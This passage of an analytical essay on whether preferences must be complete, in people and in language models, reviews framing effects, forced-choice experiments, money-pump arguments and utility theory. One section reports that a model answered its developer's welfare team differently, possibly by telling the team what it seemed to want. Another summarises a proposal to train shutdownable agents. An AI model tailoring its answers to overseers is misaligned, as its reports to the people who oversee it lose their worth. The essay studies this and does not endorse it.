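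Claude Mythos Preview preferred the change to its own circumstances 59% of the time when the question had no introduction, and 83% of the time when the question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The card also gives 91% for this second version in one place, but the results for two other Claude models suggest that the 91% belongs to a version with an added note saying that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

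These shifts are much larger than those caused by rewording. When Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, Claude Mythos Preview gave a different answer from its usual one only 8% of the time. The order of the models was also the same in every framing, so the test could show which model was most inclined to choose such changes, though it couldn't give a single rate for any of them.

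The model may have a good reason to answer the welfare team differently, since the team might act on the answer, which makes the question less hypothetical. The model could also be giving the answer the team seems to want, and the rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Newer models may be less sensitive in some respects. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the later Claude Mythos 5, that model's answers in automated welfare interviews were reasonably robust to framing, though less so than Claude Opus 4.8's. The interviews asked for the models' views, which may be easier to keep constant than trade-offs between close options.

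### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

All of these experiments made the models choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how 24 models respond when they can also answer "equal preference" or "depends". To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they asked it to choose between two actions in each of 3,000 detailed dilemmas where the same values conflicted. They then ranked 16 values by each method and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

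When the extra answers were available for stated preferences, the models used them between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. This affected the agreement between the rankings:

| Where "equal" and "depends" were available | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, with a correlation of about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| Stated preferences only | Higher for many models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
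| Stated and revealed preferences | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row comes from leaving out the neutral answers. If a model has no firm view on some pairs of values, forcing it to choose adds arbitrary answers to its stated ranking. If it can decline, the remaining comparisons better predict its choices in the dilemmas. With this method, more capable models also showed better agreement.

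The drop in the third row could come from neutral answers rather than inconsistent behaviour. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that gives a neutral answer 95% of the time ranks only six pairs, far too few to put the values in order. Versions of Mistral's 8B model also gave neutral answers almost every time in the dilemmas. A correlation between two rankings built from so few choices is mostly noise.

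These high rates are hard to interpret as gaps in the models' preferences. "Depends" may be the right answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since it depends on what someone is lying about or hiding. A model may also have learned during training to avoid taking sides on moral questions. Neither extra answer distinguishes a model that can't compare two values from one that needs more information. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, by contrast, people comparing fully described gambles said "don't know" only about 3% of the time.

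Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This slightly improved the agreement between ranking and choices for a few models but worsened it for many others, including all the Claude models tested. If the rankings had expressed priorities that the models were merely failing to apply, the reminder should have improved agreement.

### Reasoning about someone else's partial ranking

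*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* suggests that in other tasks, models may decline to answer too rarely. Its tests concern other people's preferences, which a prompt can specify exactly, so a wrong answer shows a mistake in reasoning and isn't direct evidence of whether the model's own preferences are complete.

One test asked models to compare bundles of items. Suppose a person ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d, and says nothing else. The bundle of a and b is clearly better for her than the bundle of c and d. But her ranking doesn't settle whether a and d are better than b and c, because the first bundle contains both her favourite and her least favourite item. The correct answer to that second comparison is that there isn't enough information.

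The four models tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B, almost always ranked such bundles anyway. They chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. Their answers usually didn't identify this as an assumption. Someone who relied on such a model to choose between packages of policies could end up with only her top priority.

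In a second test, the models made different mistakes. The prompt listed some of a person's comparisons between items, and the model had to work out whether they implied a preference between another pair. By transitivity, they did so only if a chain of comparisons linked the two items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often picked an item when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too soon and declare a pair incomparable when a chain did exist.

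Adding "not enough information" to a list of possible answers helped Gemini identify pairs that it couldn't rank, but it also led Claude to pick that answer for pairs with a definite ranking. So a model that often picks such an option isn't necessarily using it accurately.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

A ranking might also matter by affecting what a model does when nobody asks for a preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would write better to bring about outcomes they had ranked highly.

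They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 (9B) and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models chose between outcomes that involved saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, or adopting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

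Each model then entered imaginary competitions in four kinds of writing: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with everything else the same. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

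Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The experiment rules out a large average effect, but not an advantage of two or three percentage points.

The result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by changing other parts of the prompt:

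| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model preferred, against one it ranked low | Preferred side won 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | Appeal won 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent) | "World-class" won 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | Harmful side won 40.5% |

The appeal to make an effort led to longer entries with rarer words and, in the essays, deeper arguments. Offering preferred outcomes had no comparable effect. This doesn't seem to be due to weak incentives, since larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Even offering to save 1,000 human lives didn't lead to better writing than offering nothing. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference in the essay task.

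### Whether a preference has to show up as effort

One reply is that a preference between outcomes doesn't have to affect how hard an agent works. A professional translator may care much more about malaria than about a client's advertising campaign and still translate texts about each equally well. Her preference would show in which charity she supports. If a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another when offered both, the writing competition doesn't test for it.

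Training may make language models behave like this translator. Developers want an assistant to write good essays for every user, including those whose causes the model ranks low. Training could therefore weaken any link between a model's ranking of outcomes and the quality of its work without removing the ranking.

The models may also not have believed that the sponsor or the competition was real. The results for harmful outcomes are some evidence against this, because they show that the sponsor's promises could affect the writing. But training may have taught models to resist requests that mention harm, whether or not they believe the story, so poor writing in those cases could be a mild form of refusal.

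These replies do little to weaken Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that fitted utilities should not count as evidence of desires that motivate a model across tasks, as a person's desires often would. This matters for safety because a model that worked to bring about its preferred outcomes whenever it could would be much more worrying than one that only named them when asked. Zhou and Ackerman note that such behaviour could still appear in situations they did not test or in newer models, since they left out the latest and most expensive ones.

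Other behaviour does seem to follow models' preferences. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice on donations is close to choosing between outcomes, so a ranking should predict this kind of behaviour best. Even there, the link may not be strong. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but that among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted what it went on to do.

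### What an exchange rate between lives measures

The most contested results of this research are exchange rates between human lives, such as the claim that a model treats one Japanese life as worth several American ones. They sound like a statement of how the model would act if it had to decide whom to save. At least three things could produce such a rate:

| What the rate could reflect | What should change it |
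|---|---|
| A value: the model gives lives in one country more weight | Little, if the outcomes stay the same |
| News: the model infers other facts from the country | Stating those facts in both options |
| A role: the model answers as a certain kind of writer would | Changing the task or the audience |

The second explanation follows from Jeffrey's way of valuing a short description. Suppose a model gives a year of life the same weight in every country, and predicts that a rescued child will live another 60 years and a rescued adult another 20. If it estimates that half of the people saved in one country are children, but only a tenth in another, saving a life is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 years in the first country and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 years in the second. The exchange rate is 1.67, even though the model gives both nationalities the same weight. Researchers could test this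 explanation by stating the age of the person saved, or by comparing single years of life, as some of Trhlik and colleagues' outcomes do.

The changes between settings fit the third explanation best. A model writing a Reddit post may give the judgement a Reddit user would make. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could also have values that depend on context, as people's values sometimes do. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it thinks the user expects.

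A fixed value is still a reasonable explanation for the most stable results. Every setting gave nearly the same broad order of outcomes, and the inferences about age or audience don't seem necessary to explain why a model ranks curing Alzheimer's disease above nuclear war. A fixed value is a less convincing explanation for exchange rates between lives, because they depend on close comparisons, where the settings changed the rankings most.

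Converting utilities into numbers of lives can magnify small differences further. Suppose that doubling the number of people saved raises a model's utility by 0.2, and that saving one person from country X has a utility 0.6 higher than saving one from country Y. It then takes three doublings, or eight people from Y, to match one person from X. If a new setting raises the difference from 0.6 to 0.8, the rate doubles to sixteen. If doubling the number adds only 0.1, a difference of 0.6 gives a rate of 64. So a model whose utility rises little with the number of people saved will appear to value some lives far more than others. The European survey of health programmes had the same problem with human respondents.

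A forced choice can also create a rate where the model has no preference, because a slight habit of picking the same country would look like a higher value for its people. A small-improvement test would help detect this. If the researcher adds one person to one side, a model that considers the lives equal should choose the larger group, whichever country it comes from.

Someone who wants to use a model to allocate aid needs to know how it treats lives in that task. A bias there would do the same harm whether it came from a role the model was playing or a value it held. The settings that Trhlik and colleagues tested can't provide this information, because writing an essay about whom to help is quite different from deciding who receives a shipment of medicine.

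## What the evidence means for the completeness axiom

When people had to choose between two options they did, but many declined at least once if the experiment let them. Language models also pick an option almost every time a question demands one. Whether these results support completeness depends on what the axiom is about:

- Choice: an agent who has to take one of two options will take one.
- Attitudes: the agent ranks the options or holds them exactly equal, whether or not she ever has to choose.
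- Rationality: the agent ought to have such a ranking.

### Choice, attitudes and rationality

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call completeness of choice "almost a truism", since an observer will always see a consumer choose something. They add that it has some content, because it requires the same choice under the same conditions. By that standard, people who change a quarter of their answers to hard questions don't have complete choices. A defender of the axiom can count every changeable answer as a tie, but then "tie" means only that the answer varies.

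Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent with a preferential gap between two options can pick one arbitrarily, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete.

Gilboa and colleagues model such an agent with two rankings. The first contains only the preferences she could justify to any reasonable person, given her own goals, and it can be incomplete. The second contains the choices nobody could convince her were wrong, and it is complete because she has to decide.

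Suppose, as before, that a respondent values the end of malaria (World A) at 100 if a vaccine achieved it and 40 if mosquito control did, and values secure mammals (World B) at 80. She can say only that the chance of a vaccine is between 50% and 80%, so A is worth between 70 and 88. She can't justify ranking either world above the other, because B's value falls within that range. In the model, she chooses by the worst case, which is 70 for A, so she picks B. A questioner who saw only this choice could mistake it for a firm preference for B.

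Someone with gaps in her preferences may also find it hard to make her choices both complete and transitive. Lederman cites Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) on the contrast between psychological preferences, which are naturally incomplete, and preferences that an economist infers from choices, which are not. Suppose a respondent prefers A+ (World A with an extra clinic) to A, and has no other preference among A, A+ and B. If asked about each pair, she might choose B over A+, A over B, and A+ over A. Her choices would then cover every pair but form a cycle, even though her incomplete preferences are transitive.

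Her choices need not be irrational, since she never chose against a preference. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, similarly conclude that the small-improvement argument need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and suggest that it does so only if the underlying preferences are complete.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that a preference is only a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On this view, completeness can be a rational requirement without demanding that people already have an opinion about every possible pair of worlds. People could have complete preferences in the same way that a calculator can work out any sum without storing the answers.

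A procedure for comparing any two worlds would make completeness possible for a limited mind, but the experiments give reason to doubt that people have one. A calculator gives the same total whichever number someone enters first, whereas people comparing road safety programmes favoured one when they chose between them and the other when they filled in a missing figure to make the two equally attractive.

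### What a gap might be

Even if some people have gaps, philosophers disagree about what lies behind them. Applied to A and B, the main accounts are:

| Account | How A and B are related | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Joseph Raz) | Neither is better and they aren't equally good, with no further truth to discover | Some people still can't rank fully described options |
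| Parity (Ruth Chang) | They are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal | The same results, which don't separate parity from incomparability |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | It is neither true nor false that A is better, because "better" has no sharp boundary here | People report ranges of prices within which they are unsure |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the respondent doesn't know which | Gaps become less common when people get more information |

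The evidence that ignorance explains gaps in people's preferences mostly concerns ordinary facts, such as the mix of balls in an urn. Missing facts of this kind can't explain every gap, because some people still couldn't rank gambles after researchers gave them the exact odds. A defender of the completeness axiom can reply that these people didn't know how much weight the risk deserved. Researchers can't supply that fact, so they can't test whether people who knew it would be able to rank the gambles.

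If a gap in someone's preferences comes from vagueness, its edges should be blurred too, with no exact sum at which a person comparing a lottery with money becomes unsure. The price lists couldn't detect this blurring because participants had to mark an exact row. Asking participants again a week later might show that the edges move, but ordinary noise in their answers would also move them.

Chang's main argument for parity relies on a series of small changes. A world where one bat species is secure is clearly worse than A, so the two are comparable. Securing one more species at a time eventually turns that world into B. Chang holds that such a small change along one dimension can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and B must be comparable too.

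The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. A defender of vagueness can say that both arguments wrongly assume that a series of individually harmless steps must be harmless overall. The experiments don't help decide whether this is right, because none asked people whether two options they couldn't rank were nevertheless comparable.

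Doody points out in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that a gap in someone's preferences is not itself a belief about value, though it may correspond to one. A respondent can therefore have a gap even if one world really is better.

### The money pump from A+ to B to A

The best-known argument that rational preferences must be complete is that someone with gaps in her preferences could make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose a foundation's director prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. She has a plan that will bring about A+.

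1. Someone offers to exchange her plan for one that will bring about B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept.
2. He then offers a plan for A in exchange. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept again.
3. She now has A, although she could have kept A+ for nothing. She has lost a clinic and gained nothing in return.

The bettors who chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher were easier to exploit, because they favoured every exchange according to their own answers. But the director's preferences don't require her to accept either offer. Gustafsson notes that this makes the scheme unattractive to an exploiter, who might give her B and then find that she keeps it.

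Thornley proposes that an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the director would refuse A. She has no preference between A and B, so by her own standards keeping B is no worse than taking A.

He also proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy did force the director to keep B when she preferred A to B. The policy rules out A only because she prefers A+ to A. By transitivity she also prefers A+ to B, so both later options are worse than A+. She could have foreseen this and would not have given up A+.

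### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson thinks that following the policy is a sunk-cost error. Once the director has exchanged A+ for B, A+ is no longer available, and he argues that only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her. Choosing A at that stage is therefore not irrational. But the two exchanges together are irrational, so the mistake must be giving up A+. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up A+ was a mistake even if she would have kept B.

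This leads him to a rule of precaution: don't give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something you don't prefer to that worse version. The rule protects the director from the simple money pump but exposes her to a longer one. Let A++ be World A with two extra clinics and B+ be World B with one. She has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. She starts with A++ and receives up to four offers, which end as soon as she accepts one:

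| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B+ | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B | She keeps A++ |

She plans by working backwards:

- At offer 4, she has no preference between B and A++, so she might end up with either.
- At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with B, which is worse than B+, and can't bring her anything she prefers to B+. Precaution tells her to accept B+.
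- At offer 2, she would be choosing between A now and B+ later. She has no preference, so she might take A.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave her with A, which is worse than A+, and can't bring her anything she prefers to A+. Precaution tells her to accept A+.

She ends up with A+, although she could have kept A++ by refusing every offer. Here her preferences and the rule together require her to take the loss.

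The argument works only if the director treats her later choices as beyond her control. If she follows Thornley's policy instead, she won't accept A after refusing A+, or B after refusing B+. Refusing the first offer then leads to A++ or B+. She doesn't prefer A+ to either, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

The charge of honouring sunk costs also seems weaker here than usual. Someone who sits through a dull film because she paid for the ticket gives up an evening she would have enjoyed more, whereas the director gives up nothing she prefers when she refuses A. Gustafsson can still reply that the director's present preferences give her no reason to refuse it. But if the aim is only to avoid losses, she can do that by remembering what she turned down and sticking to her policy, without filling the gap in her preferences.

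An observer would have trouble detecting the gap in her ranking. She exchanges A+ for B and then refuses to exchange B for A, as if she ranked B at least as high as A+ and both above A. Both choices fit a complete ranking, although she would have been equally willing to keep A+.

### A set of utility functions

Without completeness, one utility function can't describe all of an agent's preferences. Aumann's theory keeps a single function, which gives X a higher number than Y if the agent prefers X, but a higher number doesn't guarantee a preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use a set of functions instead. The agent prefers X to Y when every function ranks X higher, and is indifferent when every function ranks them equally. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the agent has a preferential gap.

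Two functions are enough for the running example, one giving more weight to health and the other to wildlife:

| World | Health-weighted utility | Wildlife-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 |
| A+ | 101 | 61 |
| B | 80 | 80 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+. They disagree about A and B and about A+ and B, so she has no preference in either pair. If each clinic adds a point to A on both functions, they stop disagreeing about A and B at the twenty-first clinic, when A is worth 121 on one function and 81 on the other.

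The same functions reproduce the ranges that appear when someone with gaps compares a world with a lottery. Suppose the present world is worth 0 and a world with both gains is worth the sum of A and B, which is 180 on the health-weighted function and 140 on the wildlife-weighted one. A lottery between these two worlds is worth as much as A when the chance of the combined world is 100/180 = 56% on the first function and 60/140 = 43% on the second. She prefers A when that chance is below 43%, prefers the lottery when it is above 56%, and has no preference in between.

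Representing preferences with a set of utility functions keeps much of the standard theory. Preferences stay transitive, each function values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, and the independence axiom holds. But the theory no longer determines what an agent should do when the functions disagree. The set can also represent vagueness if each function is one acceptable way of making "better" precise.

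### Opaque sweetening

Gaps cause a further difficulty when an agent doesn't know what an option will bring. The philosopher Caspar Hare illustrated this in 2010 with a puzzle that Doody sets out. Someone has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. A fair coin decides which voucher goes into a large box and which into a regular one. Someone then adds $20 to the large box:

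| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It seems that she should take the large box, because each box gives her an even chance of either holiday and the large one also has $20 in it. But whichever way the coin landed, she would have no preference between the boxes if she could look inside both, so it is unclear why she should have one without looking.

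Doody shows that four attractive principles can't all be true for an agent with gaps. Applied to the boxes, they are:

- Neutrality: without the $20, she should be indifferent between the boxes, because they offer the same prizes with the same chances.
- Strict dominance: she should prefer the large box with the $20 to the same box without it, because it is better however the coin lands.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if she is indifferent between two options, she should prefer an improved version of one to the other.
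- Never worse: she needn't prefer the large box if its contents are not better than the regular box's however the coin lands.

Together, the principles of neutrality, dominance and sweetening require her to prefer the large box, which the never-worse principle says she needn't do.

Most philosophers in the debate give up neutrality or the never-worse principle. Hare cautiously supports taking the large box, since the agent has a reason to take it (the $20) and any reason to take the regular box applies equally to the large one. Others, including Miriam Schoenfield, hold that rationality can't require a preference that goes beyond what the agent cares about. Doody thinks both principles are contentious, because the best reason for accepting either is also a reason to reject the other.

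If a person's preferences are represented by a set of utility functions, the large box is better than the regular box, because its value is $20 higher on average under every function in the set. This assumes that the extra money is worth the same with either holiday. Someone who denies that the large box is better needs a different theory of preference.

### Lederman's result

Lederman presents a similar conflict that doesn't depend on comparing the prizes in two boxes. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two oranges for four apples. The same is true of trading two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers her a lottery with an even chance of each trade.

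On average, the lottery leaves her with one more apple and one more orange, which she would certainly prefer to what she already has. If she values lotteries by their averages, she should accept. But she will actually get one trade or the other, and she prefers neither to what she already has.

Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This follows from standard dominance reasoning when preferences are complete. Lederman proves that the principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, given other plausible assumptions. He therefore develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

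Negative Dominance is more permissive than the never-worse principle. It allows a preference for the large box, because skiing with $20 is better than skiing without it. So someone can take the large box and still decline the lottery over apples and oranges.

Declining looks less attractive if the offer will be repeated. After a hundred independent lotteries, the consumer would have about a 99.9% chance of having more of both fruits. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the whole series to what she has, because many of its outcomes are better, but it does not allow her to prefer any single lottery considered alone. Whether that is a defect depends on whether she should treat each lottery as part of a longer series.

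### Why an agent might complete its own preferences

Another argument against gaps relies on the same structure. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and saw nothing wrong with its preferences. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) claim that a system with incomplete preferences can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, by committing itself to more complete ones.

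For example, suppose the foundation will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would add four clinics but end the protection of two species, and the other would protect four more species but take away two clinics. The foundation doesn't prefer accepting either offer to refusing it, so it might refuse the one it gets. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, it gains an average of one clinic and one protected species.

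Thornley's policy doesn't by itself secure this gain, since a foundation that refuses both offers never chooses anything worse than what it turned down, and so complies with the policy. This makes Wentworth and Lorell's argument harder to avoid than the simple money pump. But the commitment is better by the foundation's original preferences only if the foundation originally prefers a lottery with a better average, which an agent that accepts Negative Dominance can deny.

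An agent that does value the average still doesn't need a complete ranking. It can plan to accept both offers and leave other comparisons open. If it completes its preferences instead, any rate between half a species and two species per clinic would lead it to accept both offers. The argument gives it a reason to adopt some rate in that range, but not any particular one. Two agents with the same incomplete preferences could therefore end up with different rankings, neither of which was already implicit in those preferences.

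### Building a full ranking from partial preferences

Armstrong, who proposed the penalty for ambiguous remote worlds, has also outlined a way to construct a person's full utility function. It starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in only one feature, such as being rich instead of poor. Each preference has a weight that reflects its strength. Researchers would collect these preferences with short hypothetical questions that don't push the person into an unusual state of mind, then extend each preference to all possible worlds and combine them.

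One version of the method assigns utilities whose differences match the weights as closely as possible, by minimising the squared errors. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, each with a weight of 1. The differences can't all be 1, so the method places X and Y 2/3 apart, Y and Z 2/3 apart, and X and Z 4/3 apart.

This works as long as the person's answers link the worlds together. If two groups of worlds have no links between them, the method gives both groups the same average utility. Suppose a respondent prefers A+ to A with a weight of 1 and has never compared health worlds with wildlife worlds. The questioner may or may not also ask her to compare B with a world where one bat species is secure, which she would rank lower with a weight of 4:

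| Did the questioner ask about bats? | A+ | A | B | Bat world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| No | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Not included |

B comes first if the questioner asked about bats, and otherwise A+ does. The respondent's attitude to A+ and B is the same either way. Armstrong could ask her to compare the groups directly, but if she can't, the full ranking depends on a convention.

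Extending preferences to distant worlds raises a similar problem. Someone may value happy conscious experiences without knowing how to tell which physical systems have them. Armstrong treats this as a question about what the person's concepts refer to, and agrees that standard machine learning can't yet answer it.

He accepts that the method leaves many details open and hopes that any reasonable choice of details would avoid disasters. That hope is plausible when nearly all of a person's partial preferences agree, as they would about a world where everyone dies. It helps less with A and B, because their ranking may depend entirely on the open details. He still wants a full ranking for a practical reason: utility functions seem more stable than other preferences in agents that can modify themselves. That is a reason to create a ranking, but it doesn't suggest that the person already had one.

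### Agents with deliberate gaps

Some gaps in preference may be worth creating. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. An agent could then work towards its goals but give up nothing to delay or hasten its own shutdown. This gap would remain however much either outcome improved, unlike the gap between A and B. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random between two options, so even noisy choices between nearly equal options would count. The definition is therefore unsuitable for identifying gaps in people, but it suits an engineer who cares only about what the agent does.

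### Completeness over the options an agent faces

Many of the difficulties come from asking for a ranking of every possible world. A foundation deciding between a malaria programme and a wildlife programme never has to rank a world where peach ice cream is the only food. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two corresponding uses of the axioms. The axioms can serve as universal statements about all conceivable pairs, in which case the theorems often require implausible alternatives. They can also serve as steps in practical reasoning that help someone derive new preferences from the ones she has, in which case she needs to consider only the available options and some variations on them.

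Gustafsson would not accept restricting the completeness axiom to the available options. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrational choices in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. But this principle supports universal completeness only if the money pump works, and an agent can avoid the pump's losses by remembering what it turned down.

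To make a decision, the foundation doesn't even need complete preferences over the available options. It only needs an option to which it prefers no other. If it can bring about A, A+ or B, it can rule out A and pick either of the others. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that when people were free not to choose a headset, a model of this general kind, with incomplete preferences and the possibility of deferring, explained their choices better than standard rational choice did.

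Restricting completeness to the options an agent can actually face limits how well her utilities can be measured. To give World A a utility of 0.7, she has to compare it with lotteries between worlds that nobody will ever offer her. If her preferences are complete only over the programmes she can fund, she can rank those programmes, but the ranking won't determine how much better one is than another. If a new programme appears that she can't compare with the old ones, she will also have no preference to guide her choice. She can still choose, and she may then treat that choice as a precedent. That would make her later choices more consistent, even if she had no preference when she made the first one.
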